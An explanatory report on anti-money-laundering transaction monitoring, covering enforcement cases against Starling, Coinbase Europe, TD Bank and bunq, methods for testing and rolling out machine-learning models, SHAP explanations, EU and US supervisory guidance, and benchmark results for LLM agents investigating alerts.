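
Starling discovered the faulty setting in January 2023, when a review found that the software had raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months. The bank had no established way of testing its screening and did not track the number of alerts. The FCA had already warned Starling in March 2021 that it was screening customers only against listed people with known links to the UK.

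After correcting the setting, Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account. The bank had also screened payments with a tool designed to screen customers, so it rechecked almost four million past payments. The recheck produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and revealed potential breaches.

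The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, partly for a separate failure in which the bank opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk or higher-risk customers after agreeing not to. Another faulty update contributed to this failure. A control meant to keep out people the bank had dropped over financial crime did not refresh properly, and 294 of them opened new accounts.

### Coinbase's unread addresses

Coinbase Europe is a crypto firm, but it has similar monitoring duties to a bank. An American sister company ran Coinbase Europe's monitoring system. Five of the system's 21 rules compared the crypto addresses in each transaction with lists of high-risk addresses. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) explains that three configuration errors prevented some matches. For example, Coinbase said the rules missed addresses separated by special characters (cryptonewz, 2025). The system had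 received the transactions, but its rules could not process all of the data.

Between April 2021 and April 2022, the five rules failed to check 30,442,437 transactions properly. These were worth about €176 billion and made up 31% of the firm's transactions. Coinbase said it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of detecting them (Insurance Journal (2025)), which fits the dates in the settlement.

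Dealing with the consequences took almost three years. The sister company had run the transactions through the rules again by August 2022, but it did not start reviewing the 184,790 that needed attention until May 2023. It finished in March 2025. Coinbase Europe was legally responsible for the monitoring but did not understand the full scale of the problem until October and November 2023. It eventually filed 2,708 suspicious transaction reports worth just over €13 million, so the €176 billion reflects incomplete checks and is a poor guide to how much money was laundered.

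| Firm | Cause | Duration | Volume affected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank | Missing codes and deliberate exclusions | At least 2012 to 2024 | $18.3 trillion from 2018 to 2024 | $1.3 billion from FinCEN, $3.1 billion in total |
| Starling Bank | Wrong screening setting | July 2017 to January 2023 | 3,049 of 3,088 listed people left out | £28,959,426, including a separate failure |
| Coinbase Europe | Three configuration errors | April 2021 to April 2022, with reviews until 2025 | 30.4 million transactions, €176 billion | €21,464,734, subject to court confirmation |

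### Why a model would inherit these failures

All three cases were failures of monitoring or screening, not of machine learning, and old software did not cause all of them. Coinbase was founded in 2012 and Starling opened its first account in 2016, so a young firm can have the same problem if it grows faster than its controls.

A machine-learning model in place of the rules would have had the same gaps. No model could have scored the ACH payments that TD Bank left out, or matched customers with the 3,049 people missing from Starling's comparison. A model may also make bad data harder to notice. When a field is empty, many systems fill in a typical value so that the model can still calculate a score, and that score looks like any other.

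Even after a bank connects a channel it had never monitored, a supervised model may give payments there low risk scores, because most past laundering in that channel will be labelled "innocent" in the training data.

New types of payment may also need different detection methods. TD Bank launched the payment service Zelle in 2017 and gave it separate codes three years later. It then added Zelle to rules designed for wire transfers, one of which produced an alert only if at least $10,000 arrived within five business days. Zelle payments were limited to $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, and the bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules. A model trained mainly on wire transfers could also miss suspicious Zelle payments.

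### Similar cases in 2026

American regulators have continued to find large monitoring gaps. UBS Financial Services, a broker-dealer, agreed to pay $125 million in August 2026, largely because it had not made changes it promised in 2018 (Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026)). The firm had not monitored more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion, according to the law firm Troutman. This is another case of a payment channel missing from monitoring, at a firm that already knew its automated system was deficient.

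In the year's largest case, Bank of America admitted violations between January 2018 and July 2025 (FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026)). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal banking regulator, found that the bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank had known for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity on to investigators (*OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026)). This resembles Merrill's problem more than TD Bank's, because at least some of the activity was lost between detection and investigation. FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion and counted the OCC's $750 million fine toward that amount (MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*).

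### Adding a model or replacing the system

A bank that wants to use machine learning can add a model to its existing monitoring system or replace that system. Much of the public advice on this choice comes from companies with a financial interest in it. Vendors of add-on models benefit when banks keep their existing systems, vendors of complete systems benefit when banks replace them, and consultants can earn fees either way.

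Adding a model to an old system is usually a smaller project than replacing the system, and the old rules remain available if the model fails. The benefit depends on where the bank connects the model. If it only sorts the alerts that the old rules raise, it can save analysts time but cannot find cases that the rules missed. Suppose 20% of cases are in a channel that doesn't reach the system, the rules catch 70% of the rest, and the model keeps 95% of those. The bank then catches 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 53% of all cases. A model that reads the data store directly can find cases that the rules missed, but it still depends on the old feeds.

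Replacing an old system gives a bank a reason to trace every payment type again. In 2023, TD Bank compared its old system's coverage with the new one's and learned how much the old one missed. One senior manager responded, "WOW, there is a significant difference especially for monetary instruments and wires!" Executives heard at least four presentations on the gaps over the next six months, but the bank added no temporary controls and acted only after a regulator found out.

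Some of the little independent evidence on how such projects turn out also comes from TD Bank. The bank began upgrading its software in late 2016 and expected to finish by October 2017, but did not finish until December 2019. It then looked for a new vendor, chose one in early 2021 and started introducing the new system in August 2024. It paused changes to its rules during both projects. Staff proposed six new rules between 2017 and 2021, and the bank introduced none of them.

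The clearest lesson from TD Bank's case is that a bank should keep repairing its old system until the new one works. When TD Bank mapped its payments for the new system, it instead planned to change the old one only for a "severe gap". The case does not show that replacement is usually a mistake, because this is one badly run bank and regulators write long orders only about failures. The bank's upgrade of its existing system was also more than two years late.

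TD Bank estimated that it would need to almost triple its anti-money-laundering staff to handle the work from the new system. A bank would probably face most of that cost even if it kept its old system and connected the missing payments to it. Comparing only software prices therefore leaves out what may be the largest expense. A bank should find out which payments its current system misses before deciding whether to replace it, since either choice can leave those payments unmonitored.

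### Counting payments and tracing fields

The simplest safeguard is a daily reconciliation, which compares the number of payments at each step. The bank should count each payment type separately and start from the ledger, as in this invented example.

| Payment type | In the ledger | In the data store | Scored by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Card payments | 120,000 | 120,000 | 119,400 |
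| Instant payments | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200,000 | 170,000 | 169,400 |

If the bank compared only the last two columns, it would conclude that the model scores 99.6% of payments, when the true share is 84.7%. The bank should also compare total amounts, because a payment that arrives twice can offset a missing one in the count. The same method works for lists. Checking that the screening software was using all 3,088 names would have revealed Starling's error on the first day.

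Record counts do not show whether the details in each record are right. TD Bank's miscoded wires would have passed a count check because they all arrived. Field checks can detect empty values, impossible dates and names that stop exactly at the length limit. They can also compare fields with each other. A bank's international identifier code includes its country, so software can flag a wire that has "US" in the country field but goes to a bank in Panama.

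Data lineage helps the bank find an error's source and consequences. For the field that contains "loan part 1", the record might show that the description comes from the ledger, that the conversion program cuts it to 35 characters, and that the model uses it to recognise loans. The record should also include the date of each change, so that the bank can identify which payments and scores an error affected. TD Bank, by contrast, could only guess that its country codes had been wrong for up to ten years. The bank also needs to test its lineage records, because a feed may no longer work as documented.

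Standard payment formats reduce the number of conversions. ISO 20022, an international standard for payment messages, has separate fields for details such as name, town and country, and allows longer names than many older formats. This extra detail can still be lost if an older program later cuts the message to fit a short field.

### Silent feeds and model failures

A bank also needs an alarm for feeds that stop. Starling's system raised no alerts for seven months. If a screening system raises two alerts a day on average, independently of each other, the probability of no alerts for d days is e^(−2d). This is 14% for one day but only 0.005% for five, so an alarm after five days without alerts would almost never be false.

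The alarm for unusual alert numbers should cover each rule, list and payment type separately. At Coinbase, 16 of the 21 rules worked as designed, so the total number of alerts could have looked normal. Even separate alarms can miss an error present from the first day, because the bank has no normal period for comparison. Planted test cases are better at catching such errors. The bank sends an invented payment with a known high-risk address or a listed name through the whole chain and checks that an alert reaches the analysts' queue.

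Starling adopted several of these measures, including rescreening daily instead of every 14 days, version control for its lists, regular tests of its settings, and statistics on alert volumes. Outside testers found its customer screening effective in November 2023 and its payment screening effective in March 2024. Starling changed many things at once, so these results do not show which measure helped most. New York makes firms attest that their monitoring meets the state's requirements, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New multi-front Enforcement Action Emphasizes Key AML Compliance Requirements*. An attestation is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and TD Bank's mistaken assessments show how easily a bank can record coverage it does not have.

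Finally, the bank needs a fallback for when the model is down or its data are incomplete. For sanctions, it can screen with a simpler method or hold payments until screening works again. For monitoring, it can let payments through, apply a basic set of rules and queue the unscored payments for the model. The fallback should also start when an important field is missing, because the model may otherwise keep producing scores from bad data. The bank also has to plan for enough staff to review alerts, since clearing the queue may produce many at once. Coinbase reran its rules within months, but nobody began reviewing the alerts until the following year.

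## Testing a model before and after it replaces old rules

A bank that replaces fixed rules with a model may miss cases that the rules would have caught. It can limit this risk by testing the model on past data, running it alongside the rules for a while and then switching over in stages.

### Testing on past data

Suppose a bank has records from January 2023 to December 2025. It trains the model on the first two years, uses the first half of 2025 to choose a threshold, and tests the model on payments from July to September 2025. It leaves out the last three months because analysts may still be working on cases from that period, and the test would count unfinished cases as innocent.

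The bank splits the data by date because a random split makes the test too easy. Laundering schemes can run for months, so a random split would put some of a scheme's payments in the training data and others in the test. The model could then score well by recognising accounts from the training data.

The bank also has to restore each customer's file to its state on the day of the payment. Suppose an analyst raised the small builder's risk rating in June, after the owner failed to produce documents for the loan. If the bank uses that rating to score payments from March, it gives the model a conclusion that staff reached three months later.

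Even a careful split of the data cannot make up for incomplete labels. Suppose 1,000 customers laundered money during the test period, but the old rules led the bank to report only 400 of them. The bank now compares two models that raise 10,000 alerts each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 400 reported launderers | 380 | 300 |
| Found among the 600 unreported launderers | 20 | 300 |
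| Recall according to the test | 95% | 75% |
| True recall | 40% | 60% |

The test favours model A, which mostly repeats the old rules, and counts model B's 300 new finds as false positives. If s is the share of launderers the bank has reported, r₁ is recall among them and r₂ is recall among the rest, then

true recall = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂.

The test measures only r₁, so it cannot show which of two reasonable models is better. It is still worth running, because if a model misses most of the known cases, those misses need to be explained.

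### Running both systems side by side

In a parallel run, the old rules and the model score the same live payments for several months. The bank still uses the old rules to choose which customers to investigate, and the model's alerts go to a separate queue. Analysts should not know which system raised an alert, since they may judge one system's alerts more leniently.

In this invented example, the bank reviews every alert from the old rules, as usual, plus a random sample of 500 of the 3,000 alerts that only the model raised.

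| Who raised the alert | Alerts | Reviewed | Suspicious cases found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Old rules only | 8,000 | 8,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Model only | 3,000 | 500 | 50 | 300 |

The old rules find 380 suspicious cases in 10,000 alerts, and the model finds about 600 in 5,000. The second figure is uncertain because the bank reviewed only a sample. The alerts that only the model raised probably contain between 220 and 380 cases, but even at the lower end, the model finds more cases in total than the old rules.

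The bank would still lose 80 cases by switching, so it needs to know why the model missed them. Some may involve a payment type that never reaches the model. Others may follow a pattern that one old rule catches well. If a single cash rule catches 60 of the 80 cases and produces 1,000 of the 8,000 alerts, the bank can keep that rule alongside the model. Together they would find about 660 cases in 6,000 alerts.

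If analysts find a suspicious customer through the model's queue during the trial, the bank has to report that customer like any other. A bank that knows its system is missing cases and leaves it unchanged also risks being fined, as Merrill Lynch was.

### Switching in stages

After the parallel run, the bank can let the model replace the old rules for a small share of customers, for example 10%, then for 50% and finally for all of them. Choosing the first group at random makes it comparable with the rest. Starting with low-risk customers limits the damage from a bad model, but success with them is weak evidence that the model will work well for high-risk businesses.

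The bank should decide in advance what would make it switch back to the old rules. Possible triggers are a sudden fall in alerts, a backlog that analysts cannot clear, or too many suspicious cases in a sample of customers the model did not flag. After switching back, the bank has to run the affected payments through the old rules, because the model may have missed suspicious ones.

The bank can switch back only if the old system still works. It has to keep the old system's data feeds, settings and sanctions lists up to date for some months after the last stage, and pay for two systems during that time. It also has to keep any rule the law prescribes, such as the US requirement to report large cash transactions, however well the model performs.

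### Reviewing customers without alerts

Below-the-line testing means reviewing a sample of customers who triggered no alert, to estimate how many cases the system misses. If the sample is small, many launderers can go undetected even when the review finds none. Suppose a bank reviews 300 randomly chosen customers without alerts and finds nothing suspicious. If p is the true share of launderers among such customers, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is therefore about 1%, so a million customers without alerts could still include up to about 10,000 launderers.

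A useful shortcut is that the upper bound after n reviews without a single case is about 3/n.

| Customers reviewed, none suspicious | 95% upper bound | Possible launderers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 |

If only one customer in 1,000 launders money, a sample of 300 is almost useless. A system that never raised an alert would pass this test 74% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. The bounds also assume that analysts recognise every launderer they review. If they recognise only half, each bound doubles.

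Banks can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling customers who scored just below the threshold. Suppose 5,000 customers fall in this band, and reviewers find six suspicious cases in a sample of 300. At that 2% rate, the whole band would contain about 100 cases, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 210. The bank can then judge whether finding about 100 more cases is worth 5,000 more alerts.

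Sampling customers who score near the threshold helps a bank set it, but cannot find launderers whose scores are very low, for example because they use a scheme the model was not trained on. The bank therefore also needs a random sample of all other customers to look for launderers the model has missed.

### Drift and retraining

A model can get worse after launch even if nobody changes it. This can happen when customers change their behaviour and new data no longer resemble the training data. DNB gives two Dutch examples. Inflation pushes more cash transactions over the reporting threshold, and a ban on cash payments above €3,000 is likely to change how customers pay. A model trained on earlier data may flag the new habits as suspicious, or miss launderers who adjust to the ban.

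A common measure of such drift is the population stability index. The bank divides customers into score bands and compares the share in each band at launch (eᵢ) with the share now (aᵢ):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

Suppose the low, medium and high risk bands contained 90%, 8% and 2% of customers at launch and now contain 85%, 11% and 4%. The population stability index is 0.026, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. But if the bank raises alerts on everyone in the high band, its analysts now have twice as many alerts to review. The high band contains so few customers that doubling it has little effect on the index, so the bank should track the highest scores separately.

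Retraining on recent data can correct drift, but it can also introduce new errors, especially if most of the new labels come from the model's own alerts. The bank should treat each retrained version as a new model, test it on past data and run it briefly alongside the current one.

The bank also needs a record of each model version, listing the training period, the features and their definitions, the threshold, the test results, and who approved it. Every score should include the model's version number. If a supervisor asks in 2029 why the builder triggered no alert in 2026, the bank can then reconstruct the decision with the model and data it used at the time.

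### When launderers adapt

Launderers may also adapt to the model. They can send small test payments, see which ones lead to questions or a blocked account, and reuse the methods that don't. Tests on past data cannot measure this, because the launderers in those data were adapting to the old rules.

Suppose a model catches 80% of 1,000 launderers. Every three months, a fifth of those still using the old method switch to one that the model catches only 30% of the time. After a year, 59% have switched, and recall has fallen to

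0.41 × 80% + 0.59 × 30% ≈ 50%.

The bank might not notice, because if the model also raises 19,980 false alerts, as in the earlier example, the total number of alerts falls only from 20,780 to about 20,485, or 1.4%. Retraining helps only if the bank has found enough cases of the new method for the model to learn from. Random reviews and warnings from the police, the FIU or other banks can each supply a few.

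### The dispute between bunq and the Dutch central bank

The Dutch online bank bunq went to court over its use of AI in anti-money-laundering checks. The dispute began when DNB, the Dutch central bank, examined bunq in November 2018. In July 2019, DNB instructed bunq to end several violations of the anti-money-laundering law, and bunq challenged the instruction.

Much of the case concerned how bunq assessed ordinary private customers. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that bunq used data analysis and AI to build a "regular user profile" with a low risk of laundering, rather than asking each new customer what the account was for. The bank assumed that most customers would fit this profile. If a customer's behaviour no longer matched it, the bank asked questions and adjusted the profile if necessary.

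DNB objected that bunq worked out the purpose of an account only after it had started monitoring payments, when the law requires this beforehand. It also argued that bunq could not recognise unusual payments if all private customers had the same profile. It criticised bunq for updating business customers' files from information it already had, without asking those customers about their purpose.

On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal rejected these objections. The law does not prescribe how a bank carries out its checks, and the tribunal held that a reasoned assumption could be enough to assess a customer's risk. bunq (2022) announced that it had won a landmark case.

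Bunq won only in part. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) notes that the tribunal upheld findings of violations concerning the source of customers' money, the identity of companies' ultimate owners and the checks on politically exposed persons. The tribunal's ruling on bunq's method also concerned whether it was lawful, not how many launderers the method caught.

### The 2025 fine

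By the time of the ruling, DNB was already examining bunq again. It had concluded in June 2021 that bunq had only partly carried out the instruction, and in December 2021 it had given the bank a last chance to comply fully. On 6 May 2025 it fined bunq €2.6 million for deficiencies between January 2021 and May 2022, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025).

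DNB had assessed 36 customer files and found the ongoing monitoring inadequate in 24. bunq replied that eight of the ten most recent files had met the standard. If so, 22 of the 26 older ones had not. DNB had deliberately chosen those 26 from customers bunq rated as high-risk, so they do not show how well bunq monitored customers in general. The fine is based on four of the files. It therefore does not contradict the 2022 ruling, which accepted a standard profile for customers who seemed low-risk.

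bunq's monitoring combined fixed rules with machine learning, as the bank explained in its objection to the fine. The software did miss things. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its decision on that objection, states that one of the four customers triggered no alerts at all, despite a striking pattern of payments for someone so young. For two others, the system ignored some payments but raised alerts on comparable or much smaller ones. bunq argued that no system is watertight and that missing fewer cases means raising more false alerts. DNB accepted that a system will miss some payments, but expected analysts to notice them when they looked at the customer as a whole.

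Much of the criticism concerned what people did after an alert. DNB's original decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V.* (2025), describes a flower trader with an expected volume of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. The system raised many alerts, and bunq asked for an explanation. The trader now expected about €1.5 million a month. An analyst called this a "very high amount" but cleared the account without further questions. In other cases, analysts explained incoming payments as "regular business expenses", although expenses are outgoing payments.

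Poor records made bunq's position worse. The bank said it had reviewed many alerts in batches, but the alert numbers in its new evidence did not match those in the lists it had supplied earlier. DNB could not establish which alerts the bank had reviewed together or what bunq had concluded.

The fine is therefore evidence of weak monitoring as a whole, but only limited evidence about machine learning. The published decisions do not separate payments that the rules missed from those that the model missed. DNB also used machine learning itself, applying an isolation forest to pseudonymised data to help select private customers' files. bunq objected that the method could be biased and opaque. DNB answered that the model only suggested files to examine and that its supervisors made the final choice.

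DNB rejected bunq's objection on 14 October 2025, and bunq appealed to the court on 24 November. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, so the appeal is probably still pending. bunq told Silicon Canals that it had continuously strengthened its systems and remained confident in its position.

### What supervisors expect

American regulators loosened their guidance in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws both the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same change for the banks it supervises. The new guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring and vendor products, but it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank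 merely for departing from it.

The guidance also leaves out simple fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents. It therefore covers a supervised model that replaces a €10,000 cash rule, but not an LLM agent that investigates the model's alerts. The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Banks are still legally required to detect and report suspicious activity, and they can be fined if they fail to do so because of a badly tested model.

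In June, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines on monitoring (AMLA, 2026), which the law firm CMS summarises in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026). Under the draft, banks would have to test their monitoring regularly and be able to explain it. A bank that materially changed its monitoring method would need a documented plan for the transition and for validating the new method. Having advanced technology would not count as proof that monitoring works. AMLA expected to finish the guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

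Supervisors can also test systems themselves. In 2025, DNB used test data to examine sanctions screening at 59 financial institutions, including 21 banks. It found that screening at banks and payment firms had clearly improved since 2022, but fifteen institutions are now making repairs. Such tests are easier for sanctions than for laundering because the supervisor knows which names should produce an alert.

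Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would require financial firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and test and monitor it accordingly. The guidelines cover AI in general, including anti-money-laundering models.

### How the EU AI Act classifies these systems

The AI Act imposes its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Outside product safety, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose appears on a list of uses in eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats this list as exhaustive. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that banks use to check for money laundering.

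The law firm William Fry also reads the draft to mean that anti-money-laundering systems will not ordinarily be high-risk unless their purpose is also linked to a use on the list. A system that a bank used both to monitor payments and to decide who gets a loan would probably be high-risk. Having an employee approve each decision would not change this, because the European Commission looks at a system's purpose, not at how much people are involved. The bank also could not avoid the classification by splitting the system into parts that jointly influence the loan decision.

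The draft guidelines date from May 2026, before the AI Act was amended in July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the list, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. The delay does not itself add anti-money-laundering systems to the list. But the guidelines are not yet final, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to interpret the Act.

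## Human review, explanations and AI investigators

An alert affects a customer only when someone acts on it. Banks rely on human reviewers to follow up on correct alerts and dismiss false ones, but a careless review can lead a bank to ignore a correct alert or close an account because of a false one. Some banks now give part of the reviewers' work to LLMs.

### What a reviewer sees and decides

An analyst who opens the alert on the small builder typically sees the payments that triggered it, the due diligence file and any earlier alerts. If a model raised the alert, the screen may also show a score and the features that increased the score most. The analyst has five main options and may combine them.

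| Decision | When it might suit the builder's case | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | The file already explains the loan and the cash | Nothing |
| Ask the customer | A loan contract could settle the matter | Questions and a deadline |
| Escalate | The lender also sends money to other firms without a clear reason | Nothing yet |
| Report | The owner has no documents, and the money leaves as cash | Nothing, because the report is secret |
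| Restrict the account | The owner does not answer, so the bank cannot complete its checks | Blocked payments or a closed account |

A report does not require proof of a crime. FinCEN explains that American banks must report transactions totalling at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that the money is criminal or that the customer is evading reporting rules. The duty also covers transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose and that the bank cannot reasonably explain after examining the facts. The builder's undocumented loan could fall under this ground. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can break the law by overlooking evidence available to its analyst. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

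### How a SHAP explanation is built

Many banks want to show analysts why a model gave a customer a high score. A common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the score among the features the model used. It adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

Suppose a model scores customers from 0 to 100 and uses only two features, cash withdrawals and income from loans. The average customer scores 4 and the builder scores 40. SHAP first calculates the model's prediction based only on the builder's cash withdrawals. It fills in the loan feature with values from other customers and averages the resulting scores, which gives 14. Doing the same with only the builder's loan income gives 10.

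The contribution of each feature depends on which one the software adds first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

| Order | Added by cash | Added by loans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash first, then loans | 14 − 4 = 10 | 40 − 14 = 26 |
| Loans first, then cash | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Average | 20 | 16 |

The parts add up to the builder's score, 4 + 20 + 16 = 40. For a model with n features, the same rule is

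score = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

where φ₀ is the average score and φᵢ is the average amount that feature i adds across all possible orders. Twenty features already form about a million combinations, so the software uses approximations or shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### What the explanation cannot show

Analysts can easily misread these numbers. Cash contributes 20 points, but if the builder's cash withdrawals were ordinary, the score would fall by about 30, to 10. The contribution is smaller than this drop because SHAP assigns part of the combined effect of cash and loans to the loans.

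The numbers also depend on the comparison group. If SHAP compared the builder with other building firms, whose average score might be 15, it would divide only 25 points instead of 36. Cash would probably account for fewer of those points, because many building firms use cash. Both explanations would be correct, but they could give an analyst different impressions.

A SHAP explanation describes the model's calculation but cannot show whether the alert is right. The SHAP contributions for the builder's alert would be the same if the lender were a relative helping out, or if an older bank system had wrongly labelled ordinary invoice payments as loans.

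SHAP also cannot show whether a proxy is justified. Suppose a recent migrant scores 34. The average score accounts for 4 points, a large transfer for 14, payments from abroad for 6, a new account for 5 and cash for 5. The last three features are linked to migration and together contribute 16 points, more than the transfer, but an analyst who sees only the top reason will think the alert is about the transfer. Even the full list shows only that the model used these features. Whether the bank may use them is a legal question that needs separate evidence.

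### Do explanations improve decisions?

Researchers interviewed twelve managers in September and October 2022, and all agreed that models for transaction monitoring should be as explainable as possible, because an employee has to act on the results. Seven of the managers worked at large Ukrainian banks, two at Ukraine's central bank and three at IT companies in Estonia, Poland and Ukraine. Employees who worked on monitoring were usually positive about AI if they understood how the system worked.

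For monitoring, the banks in this study mostly used fixed rules, simple statistical models and maps of links between accounts, and they left the final decision to a person. Because laws changed often, the banks wanted systems their own staff could alter quickly. They regarded models bought from outside as black boxes. The sample was small, most of it came from one country at war, and several managers were describing systems they were responsible for. The interviews help explain why banks are cautious, but the study did not test whether explanations improve decisions.

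In an experiment reported in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues gave professional fraud analysts real transactions in three forms: the data alone, the data with a model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation. Analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score reduced their accuracy, and adding an explanation, whether from SHAP or either of two similar methods, recovered only part of the loss.

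In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to real work. They reached very different conclusions and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Both experiments concerned online purchases, where an analyst decides quickly and the bank or shop often learns later whether the payment was fraudulent. Laundering reviews take longer and rarely get such feedback, so the results may not apply to them.

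Explanations can even make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this with text classification and law-school admission questions, and found that explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Banks still have good reasons to produce explanations, such as finding faults in a model or answering a supervisor. But the evidence gives them little reason to assume that explanations will help reviewers catch more of the model's mistakes.

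### LLMs as investigators

Besides explaining an alert, an LLM agent can gather the records, recommend a decision and draft the reasons for it. L1 AML Bench, released by the company Bretton AI in December 2026, tests 14 models on 79 first-line alert investigations, the initial reviews that decide whether a case goes further. A model passes only if it makes the right escalation decision and writes an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny. Randall reports the five best results.

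| Model | Investigations passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |

With only 79 cases, the best score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the order of these five models is uncertain. The models did worst on complex networks, and their average pass rate fell to 13% for cases with ten or more counterparties. All five models failed the same 24 cases, so even a bank that knew which model to use for each case could have passed at most 55 of the 79, or 70%.

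Across all models, decisions matched those of human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. The models therefore reached the expected decision but left an inadequate record in more than a third of attempts. Inadequate records can hurt a bank later, as bunq found when it could not show DNB which alerts it had reviewed.

The 65% is hard to judge without knowing how many cases needed escalation. If half did, guessing would match the analysts 50% of the time. If a fifth did, a model that escalated a random fifth would match them 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The figure also depends on the quality of the human answers, and Randall does not report how Bretton AI validated them. Experienced analysts can disagree about the same file, so a bank should ask how often a second analyst independently reached the same decision.

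Most of the wrong decisions came from errors of judgement rather than misread data. For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgement made up at least 70% of the wrong decisions. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless cases. Missed escalations are the more dangerous error for a bank that wants to close alerts automatically, because nobody may look at the closed alerts again.

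Bretton AI sells AI agents that investigate alerts, so it could benefit if general-purpose models look inadequate on their own. But the results also cast some doubt on its February marketing claim that AI workflows "excel at automating high-volume, repetitive L1 alert reviews" (Bretton AI, 2026), the same type of work as in the benchmark. Its agents may do better than the models alone because they add tools and checks, but Randall gives no score for them.

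A separate test by Cove Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, suggests the same weakness in judgement. Cove Labs gave models from four leading providers 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and the best models got one in three risk ratings wrong, according to O'Donoghue (2026). Some tasks have no clear right answer to test against. Taktile (2026), a software company, gives the example of searching the news for reports on a customer, where analysts have to judge whether a hit is real, credible and useful.

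*AMLBench* (2026) evaluates both how LLM agents investigate and what they conclude. The agents trace stolen cryptocurrency from real incidents, the largest of which, the Bybit case, has about 2.62 million transfer records. The benchmark counts how many relevant transfers an agent retrieves and how many of those it includes in its final answer. Banks could measure both too, because an agent that omits evidence it has found needs a different fix from one that never finds it. *AMLBench* also runs each model three times on the Bybit case and records runs that end without an answer.

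Some designs make it easy for a person to review the analysis before a report is drafted. OpenAI's *Evidence-grounded AML agent with Bedrock*, a sample program for developers, uses one agent for analysis and another for drafting. A bank could have an analyst approve the findings before the second agent writes them up, because polished text may make a weak conclusion look more convincing.

### Why reviewers go along with the software

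Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine output. This is difficult when the output is nearly always right.

Suppose an LLM reviews 1,000 alerts, of which 40 are true. It wrongly recommends closing 30% of the true alerts and escalating 20% of the false ones.

| | Recommends closing | Recommends escalating |
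|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 12 | 28 |
| False alerts | 768 | 192 |

An analyst who accepts every recommendation to close will be right in 768 of 780 cases, or 98.5%, but the 12 mistakes make up almost a third of the true cases. After a few weeks of recommendations that are nearly always right, the analyst may feel that reading each file carefully is a waste of time.

The value of a second look depends on how often it really happens. If m is the share of true alerts the LLM wrongly closes, c is the share of its closures that analysts properly investigate, and h is the share of mistakes they recognise when they do, then

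share of true alerts lost = m × (1 − c × h).

With m = 30% and h = 80%, the loss falls to 6% if analysts investigate every closure. If they investigate only one in ten, the loss is 27.6%, even though a person has formally approved every decision.

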